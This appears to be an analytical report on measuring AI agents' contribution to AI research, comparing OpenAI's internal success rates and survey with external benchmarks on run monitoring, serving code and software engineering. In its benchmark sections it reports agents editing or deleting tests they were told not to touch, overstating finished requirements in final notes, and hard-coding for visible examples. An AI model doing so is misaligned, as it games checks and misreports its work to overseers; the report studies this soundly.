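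### Spotting a failing run early

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict that a training run will fail. It compared 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones, using only measurements from before the failures. When the measurements ended 2% of the planned training before the failure, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they ended 10% before the failure, the language models did so only 61% to 67% of the time.

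Zhao and colleagues also tried the models as live monitors, checking each run at intervals and allowing one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The language models caught 36% of the failures. A much simpler statistical method that used only features of the curves caught 41%. The only monitor to catch more than half tracked a measurement that the researchers had already used to label 38 of the 100 runs as failures.

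These results don't contradict the 79% success rate, because predicting a failure is harder than noticing one that has already happened, and OpenAI's agents could probably also read hardware logs and inspect the model's output. But the results do make it unlikely that the agents reached 79% mainly by predicting failures.

The models were much better at comparing runs when they knew what was different about them. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model 72 times. Some runs included a code change that took effect only after the part shown to the forecasters. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Choosing whichever run was ahead would have been right 46% of the time.

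Seeing three similar past runs also reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error in forecasting loss curves by 39%, whereas letting the models run code and search the literature made little difference. An AI company has a large archive of its own runs, which could give its agents an advantage that public tests don't measure.

### A hundred monitored runs

Suppose an agent monitors 100 training runs, of which 80 have no fault. If it always reports "no problem", it is right 80 times and catches nothing. Two other measures would reveal this:

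detection rate = faulty runs the agent flags ÷ all faulty runs

false-alarm rate = healthy runs the agent flags ÷ all healthy runs

An agent that always reports "no problem" is as useless as one that flags every run. The first flags 0% of faulty runs and 0% of healthy ones, and the second flags 100% of both.

| Agent | Faults caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 80 | Correct reports, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
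| Always reports "no problem" | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Slow to raise an alarm | 3 | 4 | 79 |
| Quick to raise an alarm | 15 | 16 | 79 |
| Performs like the language models in Zhao and colleagues' live test | 7 | 16 | 71 |

Two of these agents are right about 79 runs, but one catches three faults and the other 15. Most researchers would want the second agent for an expensive run, since 16 unnecessary alarms would probably do less harm than missing 12 more faults. An agent that performed like the models in Zhao and colleagues' test would catch a third of the faults but be right less often than an agent that never raised an alarm.

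None of EconoTimes, The Rundown AI and OpenAI's September publication gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for OpenAI's agents. The two outlets also don't report how many of the monitored runs were healthy, or how the classifier labels a task in which nothing went wrong.

How hard it is to reach 79% depends heavily on the share of healthy runs. If only half of 100 runs were healthy, an agent that never raised an alarm would be right about 50. An agent that raised two false alarms would have to catch 31 of the 50 faults to be right about 79. It might also have to repair the faulty runs, since Epoch AI counts repairs as part of monitoring.

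The share of runs that are healthy depends partly on their size. At Llama 3's failure rate, an agent watching for eight hours overnight would see at least one interruption on more than nine nights in ten. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 64 chips would be interrupted about once a month, although bugs and bad settings could still cause trouble. OpenAI's researchers run many experiments, most of them presumably much smaller than Llama 3, so it is plausible that many of the successes were correct reports that nothing was wrong.

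### How serving code works

A server running a language model first processes the user's whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding. Prefill time determines how long the user waits for the first word, and decoding speed determines how fast the rest appears.

For each new token, the model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on everything earlier in the conversation. Recalculating the results for all the earlier tokens every time would be very slow, so the server keeps them in memory, in a key-value cache. Each token takes up

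2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

The factor of 2 accounts for the cache storing both a "key" and a "value". Heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. For example, a model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs about 262 kilobytes for each token. A coding session of 100,000 tokens would need 26 gigabytes. Three such sessions would nearly fill a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, leaving no room for the model.

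Serving one user at a time would waste most of a chip's capacity. During decoding, the chip spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory, and a single read can serve many requests if the server batches them. Since requests arrive at different times and vary in length, a good server keeps adding new ones to the batch and removing finished ones. Larger batches produce more text in total, but they need more cache memory and can slow each user's answer. One very long prompt can also delay everyone else's answers while the server processes it.

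If a model is too large for one chip, engineers split it across several, which then exchange partial results many times for every token. Engineers also write kernels, small programs that control how a chip carries out one operation, such as attention. Neither the splitting nor the kernels should noticeably change the model's answers. But doing the same additions in a different order changes the rounding, so tiny differences are normal, and whoever writes the code has to distinguish them from differences caused by a bug.

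### What one change can break

Suppose an agent changes how the server lays out its cache. The old code reserves one continuous stretch of memory for each conversation, long enough for the longest possible answer, and wastes most of it when the answer is short. The new code divides the cache into small blocks, which can be anywhere in memory, and keeps a table of where they are. This well-known technique is called paged attention.

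The agent has to rewrite the attention kernel to look up each block. If the kernel reads a block from the wrong place, the server may keep running and generate fluent text without using part of the conversation. This may happen only when the prompt is too long to fit in one block.

The scheduler, which decides when each request can start, now has to count free blocks. *ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, running on the model Qwen3.8-Max, that made its server's rules for admitting requests too strict. The agent tested the new rules with a short prompt and a replay in which 11 requests finished, but prompts within a certain range of lengths could never start, even after all other requests had finished. The final test stalled on a prompt of 315,000 tokens.

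Blocks also let conversations share memory. If a thousand prompts open with the same instructions, the server can store that opening once, but it must keep track of which conversations still use each block. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, an agent running on Kimi K3 built a cache that stored a shared opening correctly the first time and crashed when the same opening came up again. The agent had retested its server with a single long prompt, which involved no sharing.

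When memory runs out, the server may have to pause a conversation and restore its blocks later. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 tested this by shrinking the cache until its server had to pause requests. The agent found that the server sometimes produced invalid output because it was reading parts of the cache it had never filled. The server passed all three stress tests with the agent's repair and none after the researchers removed it.

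If several chips share the model, the new layout also has to work on all of them. Even then, the change may help less than expected, because reading scattered blocks can be slower than reading one continuous stretch.

### How agents do on serving tests

Agents can nevertheless do much of this work on their own. Zhong and colleagues gave agents eight hours to build a complete server for a particular model and set of chips. The score was the value of the tokens the server delivered within two speed limits, divided by the cost of the chips. Eleven models each attempted three such assignments. Of the 33 servers, 22 passed the checks and 13 beat the better of two widely used open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat both on all three assignments, once by a tiny margin. Of the 11 servers that failed the checks, 8 had shown a related symptom before the agent submitted them.

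Most engineers, though, work on a server that already exists. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) turns recent changes to SGLang into 53 tasks, each with hidden tests. The reference solution to the median task changes 553 lines in seven files. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest pass rate, 75% each, without human help.

That is three times the 25% that OpenAI estimated for its own agents, and OpenAI's researchers probably had newer models by October. So agents can write serving code in general, and something about the tasks at OpenAI, or the way OpenAI judged them, must have made unaided success much less common there.

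Agents did less well at making a server as fast as possible. *InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave older models two hours to speed up a server on one chip without making the language model noticeably less accurate. Only 65% of the 180 runs passed the checks for accuracy and cheating. The best agent made the server about 8 times as fast as a basic version, while an automated search through the settings of vLLM made it 11.5 times as fast in the same two hours. The agents could name many suitable techniques but tried few of them. In the median run, the agent tested only one non-default set of vLLM settings. Some agents submitted a broken server after measuring a good one.

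The harder part of writing serving code may now be fitting a change into the rest of the server, rather than writing kernels. In Williams and colleagues' tests of eleven models, tasks involving kernels, number formats and performance had the highest pass rate of any group, at 74.6%. Tasks that involved making the server support new models and computing backends had the lowest, at 42.9%. Writing kernels had looked like an obvious weakness in 2025, when leading models beat the kernels in PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI, less than 20% of the time on the KernelBench test, according to *InferenceBench*.

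### Explaining the gap

Monitoring tasks may be shorter, but the October rates suggest that length explains only a small part of the gap. OpenAI could settle this by publishing success rates for monitoring and serving tasks of the same length.

Another possible reason is that OpenAI's code is private. Models may have learned a lot about SGLang from public code during training, which would make the tasks in SWE-Serve easier. But agents working on other kinds of code at OpenAI also worked in a private codebase, and the success rate for all building tasks was 43%. Unfamiliar code can't be the whole explanation unless OpenAI's serving code is much more unusual than its other code.

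Serving code also has to meet several goals at once, such as speed, low memory use and accuracy. The evidence that this makes it harder for agents is mixed. In InferenceBench, the best agent achieved 82% of the speedup from the best automated search when the only goal was a fast first token, and 64% when it had to balance three kinds of speed. However, when the only goal was to handle many requests, the best agent reached just 66% of what SGLang achieved with its default settings. At OpenAI, agents also had a success rate of only 29% at building environments, which usually don't have users waiting for an answer.

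There is better evidence that agents struggle when a change affects many parts of a system. Williams and colleagues found an average pass rate of 69% for tasks whose tests covered one part of the server, such as scheduling or memory management, and 48% for tasks whose tests covered several. Among tasks that needed a GPU, the pass rate was 21 percentage points lower when the server had to keep stored information correct from one operation to the next, and 29 points lower when overlapping requests had to work together, though only six tasks tested the latter. Writing a new cache layout involves all of these difficulties, while reading the logs of a training run involves none of them because the agent changes nothing.

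The need for approval could widen the gap further if the classifier counts a person's permission as an intervention, because an agent that finds nothing wrong with a training run has no reason to ask for permission. The Rundown AI mentions a case in which Anthropic's Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

The success rate also depends on how strict the tests are. For 19 of their tasks, Williams and colleagues had tests that started a real server and sent it requests. Agents' code passed all the tests 45.9% of the time. When the researchers left out the tests on a running server, the same code passed 69.4% of the time. Part of this increase would have come from removing any tests. In a comparison on 12 tasks, leaving out tests on a running server let through about 16 more pieces of code on average, while leaving out an equal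 number of other tests let through 8 more.

Some monitoring work is also easier for an agent to check than serving code, though this doesn't apply to silent faults. After restarting a crashed run, the agent can see within minutes whether training has resumed and try something else if it hasn't, whereas a serving change may fail only under real traffic.

Comparing OpenAI's published rates across other groups of tasks gives only a rough test of whether task length and unfamiliar code help explain the gap. The rates can't separate the effects of easier checking, conflicting goals, the risk of breaking something and a stricter standard, because monitoring and serving code differ in all of these respects. OpenAI could learn more from its own records by separating the monitoring tasks in which an agent had to repair something from those in which it only watched. To compare the standards, it would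 have to run a new test, such as planting known faults in training runs and counting how many the agents catch.

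## What OpenAI's researchers said in the survey and interviews

OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its researchers about agents and conducted ten interviews. It asked survey respondents what they would give up to keep the agents. In the interviews, researchers described how they worked with agents and what went wrong, including kinds of bad work that a success rate doesn't always reflect.

### What researchers would trade for agents

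In the survey, OpenAI asked researchers to imagine losing frontier agents, the most capable ones, for three months, and to estimate how much of their team's headcount they would give up to get them back. The median answer was 40%, The Rundown AI reported. When researchers could give up their team's computing power instead, the median was 30%. It rose to 50% when they imagined making that choice in January 2027.

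The first answer implies that agents raise each person's output by less than 67%. Six people doing the work of ten would each be getting 67% more done if output were proportional to headcount, but AI research also needs compute. If four people left a team of ten, the other six would have more chips each, so the team would lose less than 40% of its output even without agents.

A standard formula from economics allows for this:

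output = *g* × people^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*).

Here *g* is the boost from agents, and *a* (between 0 and 1) describes how much output depends on people rather than compute. People and compute are fractions of what the team has now, so a full team without agents has an output of 1. If a researcher would give up at most 40% of headcount to keep agents, then *g* × 0.6^*a* = 1. If the same researcher would give up at most 30% of compute instead, then *g* × 0.7^(1 − *a*) = 1. Both equations hold when *a* is about 0.41 and *g* is about 1.23, so these answers imply that agents raise output by about 23%.

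| Median answer | Implied gain if output is proportional to what the team gives up | Implied gain under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of headcount | 67% | 23% |
| 30% of compute | 43% | 23% |
| 50% of compute, in January 2027 | 100% | 50% |

The 23% isn't an estimate of the real gain, because nobody knows whether the formula fits OpenAI's research. The same survey answers are consistent with gains that differ by a factor of nearly three, depending on an assumption the survey didn't test.

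The answers also reflect the disruption of suddenly losing the agents. By October, most researchers were running several agents at once, and many had presumably planned their projects around them. Losing the agents for three months would hurt such a team more than never having had them. Researchers who imagine giving up 40% of a team may also picture losing its least productive members, who might do only 20% of the work.

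The meaning of the answers also depends on the wording of the question, which The Rundown AI paraphrases as a trade for "three months of access to frontier agents". Respondents who assumed they could still use slightly older agents were valuing only the newest models' advantage over those, while any who imagined writing all their code by hand were valuing agents as a whole.

The question is still useful because it is about value to the team rather than time saved. An agent might draw fifty graphs in ten minutes that would have taken a person two days. But if the researcher would otherwise have drawn only the two that mattered, the gain in speed is worth very little, and a sensible respondent would leave the other 48 out of the calculation.

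Researchers would also give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their compute, which suggests they consider compute scarcer. This is consistent with OpenAI's comment in September that compute limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

### Who answered

The respondents use OpenAI's newest models all day and know the work well, but many probably have a financial interest in the company's success, and they were answering their employer. None of them had to carry out the trade between people and chips, and those who don't manage a team may never have faced that choice.

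The Rundown AI doesn't report how OpenAI chose the 101 respondents or how many people didn't answer the survey. A random sample of that size would be large enough to give a rough median, but if enthusiasts were more likely to reply, the median would be too high, and collecting more replies in the same way wouldn't correct it. OpenAI's broad definition of "researcher" adds to the uncertainty, because a manager and an engineer who maintains servers may value agents very differently.

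Ten interviews can't establish how common an experience is, but they can uncover problems that nobody thought to ask about. If a problem affects one in five researchers, ten randomly chosen interviewees will include at least one of them 89% of the time. If it affects one in twenty, the chance is 40%. OpenAI chose which remarks to publish, so the critical ones are more credible than the praise.

### What went wrong and what got faster

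Interviewees said that agents had produced unusable or repetitive data and based analyses on invalid assumptions. For example, an agent could compare two models' scores without accounting for the easier version of the test that one of them was given. The program would run without errors and draw a convincing graph, but the conclusion would be wrong.

They also complained about poor proposed code changes, which they called "AI slop", slang for low-quality material that AI produces in bulk. At most software companies, a colleague reviews a change before it is added to the shared code. An agent may take only minutes to write a long change that duplicates existing functions, and the reviewer may then take an hour to work out what is wrong with it. The person who launched the agent saves time partly by leaving work to the reviewer.

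Some researchers routinely checked one example before letting an agent do the rest. This is a good way to catch misunderstood instructions, which will probably affect every item, but it usually misses occasional mistakes. If 5% of the items in a dataset are bad, one randomly chosen example will look fine 95% of the time, and a researcher would have to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one. A researcher also can't spot repetition across items by checking only one.

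The habit could also lower OpenAI's success rates. If a researcher corrects the first of 1,000 examples and the agent then does the rest perfectly, the task may not count as an unaided success, even though the agent was very useful.

Interviewees said that some validation work that used to take about two weeks now takes days. Validation means checking that a change or result holds up, which often involves running many similar tests and comparing the results. Agents are well suited to this once someone has decided what the tests should look for.

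The effect on a whole project would be smaller. If a project of 40 working days includes ten days of validation and agents cut those to two, validation becomes five times as fast but the project shortens by only 20%, to 32 days. OpenAI said in September that as automation progresses, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

### Who had the ideas

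OpenAI also asked where the ideas behind two of its models came from. According to The Rundown AI, interviewees credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

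If agents now supply some ideas of their own instead of only carrying out people's, that matters more for recursive self-improvement than faster debugging. But "helped generate" could describe an agent that proposed an original method, or one that produced a table in which a person noticed something odd. The ideas were also a sample, and a different sample might have given the agents more credit for the first model or less for the second.

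The interviewees could be biased in either direction. Researchers build careers on their ideas, so they may remember an agent's suggestion as their own. But OpenAI has announced that it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and employees who believe in that goal may be quick to see signs of progress toward it.

Usage records can't settle the question. Planning was a tiny part of agents' output in OpenAI's September analysis, but an important idea may take up just one sentence in a session full of code. In the same publication, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. That is consistent with agents suggesting ideas and people choosing among them.

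### Felt speed and measured speed

OpenAI wrote in September that many of its staff believed agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who had contributed to their projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on.

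Beforehand, they expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, which may explain where the time went. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Yet more than two thirds kept using the AI code editor after the trial, perhaps because it made the work less tiring or because they expected to improve with practice. So someone may sincerely want to keep a tool that isn't saving them any time, and the answers to OpenAI's trade-off question can't rule that out.

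METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Unlike the first trial, it suggested that AI saved developers time. Those returning from the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits needed 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the trial was likely to miss the work on which AI helped most. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR decided to change the trial's design.

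The slowdown found in early 2025 can't be assumed to hold at OpenAI in late 2026, because the developers then used much weaker models and mostly worked alongside them instead of delegating whole tasks. The gap between how fast they felt they worked and their measured speed is more relevant, because a researcher running four agents is even less able to judge how long each job would have taken by hand. That researcher could now either overestimate or underestimate the time saved.

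METR's August analysis of public results, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), followed records in seven areas where people have tried for years to make algorithms more efficient, including a chess program, file compression and the training of a small language model. Language models had contributed to the records in two of the areas, but none of the seven showed a clear change of pace. The analysis did find such changes in mathematics and in the discovery of security flaws. Researchers can thus be right that AI helped with a particular improvement even when the field is advancing at its usual speed.

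Evidence from inside the companies supports the researchers' impressions more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which found progress at roughly twice its earlier pace. That is consistent with what both Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. It gives some reason to believe OpenAI's staff when they say agents speed up their research, but not to accept any particular number from them.

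### Poor work that counts as finished

The interviews and the usage records agree on several points. Faster validation is consistent with the decline in requests for technical support, which OpenAI's staff also attributed to agents. The complaints about research judgment are consistent with the small amount of planning in agents' output, since researchers are unlikely to leave decisions to agents whose judgment they distrust. Complaints about code and data are also to be expected when agents complete 43% of building tasks without help.

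The complaints also suggest that the success rates could be too high, because some errors are found only after a task has been classified. Suppose an agent creates a dataset with the right number of items in the right format. The dataset loads without errors, the researcher moves on, and the classifier labels the task a success. If someone discovers two weeks later that a third of the items are near-copies of one another, the task will still be recorded as a success unless OpenAI rechecks old sessions.

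OpenAI's mathematical work is a public example of how late such mistakes can surface. The Rundown AI reports that the company released results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. Those papers had many expert readers, while an internal analysis of a minor experiment may have only one, who is also supervising several other agents.

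Even a modest amount of hidden bad work would reduce what researchers gain from delegating. If a task takes time *T* by hand, the agent's result is usable with probability *p*, and the researcher spends time *r* on instructions and checking, then delegating takes *r* + (1 − *p*) × *T* on average, because the researcher does the task by hand when the result is unusable. Delegating saves time only if *r* is less than *p* × *T*.

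At October's 46% success rate, a researcher can spend up to 83 minutes on instructions and checking for a three-hour task before delegation stops saving time. If a quarter of those successes later turned out to be slop that somebody had to redo, the limit would fall to 62 minutes, but the recorded success rate would still be 46%.

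## Controlled tests of software engineering

A controlled test can expose poor work that appears as finished in usage records, because evaluators define a correct result beforehand and usually hide some of the checks from the agent. Evaluators also give every model the same tasks, so the results don't depend on what researchers choose to delegate.

Evaluators also tend to choose tasks that are hard for current models, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. Benchmark scores may therefore understate how well models do everyday work, just as OpenAI's success rates may overstate it.

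Tests are also less realistic than real work. Automatic checks are quick and reusable, as METR (2025) pointed out, but they can't easily judge qualities such as how good the documentation is. In most tests, only the agent edits the code. *SWE-Touch* found that in the real sessions it analysed, users changed the code themselves 59% of the time. When the researchers inserted small edits that conflicted with the task, the average success rate of nine models on a standard bug-fixing test fell by 7.7 percentage points. In 63% of the failed runs, the agent had left the conflicting edit untouched.

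### A simulated software company

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei et al., 2026) restored some of this realism by putting agents to work in a simulated software company. It has 101 development assignments in 11 programming languages, each for a different real repository (a project's stored code and its history). In each assignment, the agent has 26 simulated colleagues, who each know only part of what it needs.

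*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a test in which an agent starts with a note of about 200 words and has eight hours to find out what to build, write and test it, and leave a note about what it has done. The agent can search a project board, documents, chat logs and old proposals for code changes. Six colleagues, on average, know the important requirements, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all the colleagues. The reference solution adds an average of almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files.

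| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed, of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 |
| Seed Evolving, the best of the other nine | 39.1% | 1 |

The middle column counts tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the new features work. To complete an assignment, an agent had to pass all of them without breaking anything that already worked (Antipov, 2026, *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны*).

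If every assignment counts equally, an agent with a test score of 63% could have completed any share of its assignments from zero to 63%. For example, if each assignment has ten tests, an agent that passes six or seven of them every time scores about 63% and completes no assignments, while an agent that passes all ten tests in 63% of assignments and none in the rest gets the same score and completes 63%.

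An agent is less likely to complete an assignment that has more requirements. If it has a 63% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all six in an assignment is 0.63⁶, or about 6%. An assignment can fail because the agent misunderstood one rule about who may see a customer's records, even if everything else works.

### When agents know the requirements

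To see how much of the problem came from missing information, Lei and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. The models' test scores rose by about 16 percentage points, to nearly 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither completed more assignments than before.

In the example with six independent requirements, a rise from 63% to 79% would nearly quadruple the completion rate, to 24%. The real mistakes evidently weren't spread that evenly. The agent probably got several things wrong in most assignments, and knowing the requirements fixed some of them but seldom all. With 101 assignments, a small improvement could have gone undetected, but a quadrupling is unlikely to have.

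On average, Claude Opus 5.5 put 93% of its first questions to the right colleague, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Cornelißen reports that it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed because of the code, even though the agent knew the requirement.

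Its final notes listed 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them failed their tests. Agents also changed or deleted test code in 15 of 94 assignments that explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests. If OpenAI's classifier accepts a passing test as evidence, it needs to check whether the agent edited the test.

The simulated colleagues are a weakness of the experiment, since real ones might volunteer a forgotten requirement or get tired of questions. Another weakness is that a different language model classified the agents' behaviour. But agents failed in similar ways in *CoworkerBench* (2026), another test in a simulated organisation. They failed 573 checks by waiting past a known deadline and 274 by not asking the person who had the answer.

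### Examples and hidden tests

An agent can also seem to have finished a task because its program works on the examples the agent has seen. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this by asking coding agents to build, extend or improve other agents. One of its 25 tasks calls for an agent that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agent receives a written description of everything the product must do and two examples to test its work on. When it has finished, the researchers freeze the product and run it on six new cases, which cover parts of the description that the examples leave out.

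The main comparison used five models in OpenAI's Codex harness, including GPT-5.6 Sol but not the newer GPT-6 models. On the ten tasks that involved building an agent from scratch, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 19.1 out of 100 on the new cases. The average over all 50 runs was 11.2. The eleven runs that finished with at least 90 on the examples averaged only 9.9 on the new cases, so a nearly perfect score on the examples was no evidence that the product would work for the customer.

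In one of those eleven runs, the agent had written code specifically for its two examples. Agents also tailored code to the examples they could see when they had to improve an existing product. On a set of tasks called PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro added rules that recognised keywords from the kinds of task it could see. Its product gained 59.4 points on the visible tasks and lost 15.1 on the new ones.

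The researchers traced 270 attempts to run the from-scratch products on new cases, and 58% failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or took too long. Reading the code wouldn't have revealed the problem. With the weakest of the five models excluded, products that scored zero received an average code quality score of 44.2 from an AI judge, against 45.8 for the rest.

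In a smaller experiment with the PDF task, providing four examples instead of two did not raise the average score. Products built without examples all scored zero, those built with two averaged 34.3, and those built with four averaged 33.2.

Agents did somewhat better at adding features to an existing agent, where the top average score was 31.6. All these scores include partial credit, so 31.6 doesn't mean that an agent finished about a third of its tasks.

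### Partial credit

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a working program to copy, which leaves less room for disagreement about what the customer wants. The agent can run the program and read its user documentation, but it can't read the source code or use the internet. It has to write a new program that behaves the same way. To copy a file compressor, for example, it might compress a few files, work out the rules from the results, and try to write code that follows them. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and the video software FFmpeg.

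Hidden tests then check whether the copy behaves like the original. In May 2026, none of nine models passed all the tests for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. The median program has 770 tests, so a copy that passes 95% of them still fails about 38 and, under all-or-nothing scoring, gets the same score as a copy that won't start.

Partial credit can instead overstate an agent's success. If 700 of the 770 tests covered one common command, an agent could reproduce only that command and score 91%. Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably match the share of the program that works.

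The company Vetto tried to make partial credit more meaningful in *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 new tasks of the same kind. Five AI models write tests for each program in up to 15 separate attempts, and Vetto then removes redundant tests. Other agents look for ways to cheat, and people make the final decisions about each task.

Newer models appear to do much better on the original ProgramBench, though it's hard to tell by how much. On 1 September, AnotherWrapper's *ProgramBench* (2026) leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.6% without stating what the percentage measured. If it was the share of programs finished, agents had nearly solved the benchmark in four months, but if it was the share of tests passed, the model may have finished very few programs.

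The scoring rule makes a large difference in other tests too. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents scored 78.1% on average in Stripe's test of connecting software to its payment system, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* tests whether agents can add features and investigate bugs in a way that suits the existing code. It has a basic success rate and a stricter "tasteful" one. Snorkel AI also publishes a test of how code deteriorates as agents keep working on it, with separate success rates for core functions and for a strict standard.

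| Test | Model | More lenient measure | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CoWork | GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% of new tests | 7.9% of assignments |
| Stripe's test | All runs | 78.1% average score | 29.4% of runs |
| Senior SWE-Bench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% basic | 39.3% "tasteful" |
| Snorkel AI's test of deteriorating code | GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 69.4% core | 16.3% strict |

Each row gives two measures of the same work, and the better measure depends on how the code will be used. A program that passes most of its tests may save days for an engineer who is going to finish the job, but if the code is going straight into a payment system, one failed check can matter more than all the ones that passed.

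### Time, harness and luck

More time probably wouldn't have helped most of these agents. In the May tests on ProgramBench, agents had six hours but submitted their work voluntarily in 98% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 ended 49 of its SWE-CoWork runs with part of the assignment unfinished. By contrast, on most of the AgentSWE feature-addition tasks where DeepSeek-V4-Flash delivered nothing, it worked until its budget ran out.

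The harness can also affect an agent's score. In AgentSWE, GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 on the PDF task with Codex and 42.8 with another harness, OpenCode. But on a task about controlling a desktop computer, it scored 3.2 with Codex and zero with OpenCode.

Those comparisons used one run each, and luck can produce differences just as large. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol add the same feature to a tutoring agent three times, using the same harness, and it scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

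### Tests on which agents do well

Agents have done much better on some other demanding tests. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) has a single large task, which is to rewrite the live collaboration part of a document editor. The old version kept crashing, and patches weren't enough. Two senior engineers who rewrote the same code scored 89 and 96. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 91, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5. The result shows that an agent can redesign a complicated system well, but one codebase isn't enough to compare agents with engineers in general.

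DeepSWE tests models on new problems that people wrote for real repositories, so a model can't have memorised the solutions. One task is to add a feature to a programming language that selects every second or third item in a list. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the problems, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. GPT-5.5 is older than the models that completed so few assignments in SWE-CoWork.

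The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. The example from DeepSWE is a single feature that can be described in one sentence, whereas an assignment in SWE-CoWork combines many requirements, some of which the agent has to get from colleagues. The SWE-CoWork assignments are also larger. Few people could write 3,000 lines of good code in an unfamiliar repository in eight hours, so a new employee might not complete many of these assignments in that time either.

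### Serving code and environments

OpenAI's estimates of 25% for serving code and 29% for environments can't be compared directly with any of these scores, because the tasks and the ways of judging success were different. A success rate of 8% on one set of tasks and 25% on another doesn't show which set was harder.

The kinds of failure can still be compared. SWE-CoWork shows how an agent can get most parts of a job right and still not finish it. This fits the lower pass rates that Williams and colleagues found for changes that affected several parts of a server. Colleagues may also know requirements for serving code that nobody has written down, such as which customers send unusually long prompts. An agent that doesn't ask about them, or forgets to follow up, will need a correction later.

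AgentSWE is the closer comparison for environments. A training environment has to respond sensibly to whatever a model tries, including things its author never thought of. An agent might build one that works on two sample attempts but rewards a wrong answer on the third. This could help explain the 29%, though building an environment is a different job from building an agent, and AgentSWE didn't include OpenAI's latest models.

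OpenAI's models aren't unusually weak at programming. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 164 on Epoch AI's index of software engineering benchmarks, close to Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Private code may be part of the difficulty. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on code licensed from companies, with tasks such as calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. The leader, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, compared with a basic success rate of 57.9% on Senior SWE-Bench, which uses open-source code. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and they may be harder for other reasons, such as each company's own business rules.

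Newer models haven't removed the gap between benchmark scores and finished work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities.

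## Controlled tests of machine-learning research

An agent can write and run an experiment correctly and still waste the compute if the experiment couldn't have answered the question. Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run, decide when to stop them and interpret the results. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. MLE-bench, an early benchmark from the same year, tested agents on 75 contests from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. According to *FML-bench* (2025), MLE-bench emphasised jobs such as managing data and formatting submissions, which may draw attention away from an agent's understanding of machine learning.

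Tests from 2026 cover more of the research itself. Some only require the agent to improve a score, while others require it to invent a method or answer an open question.

### Training a small model in fewer steps

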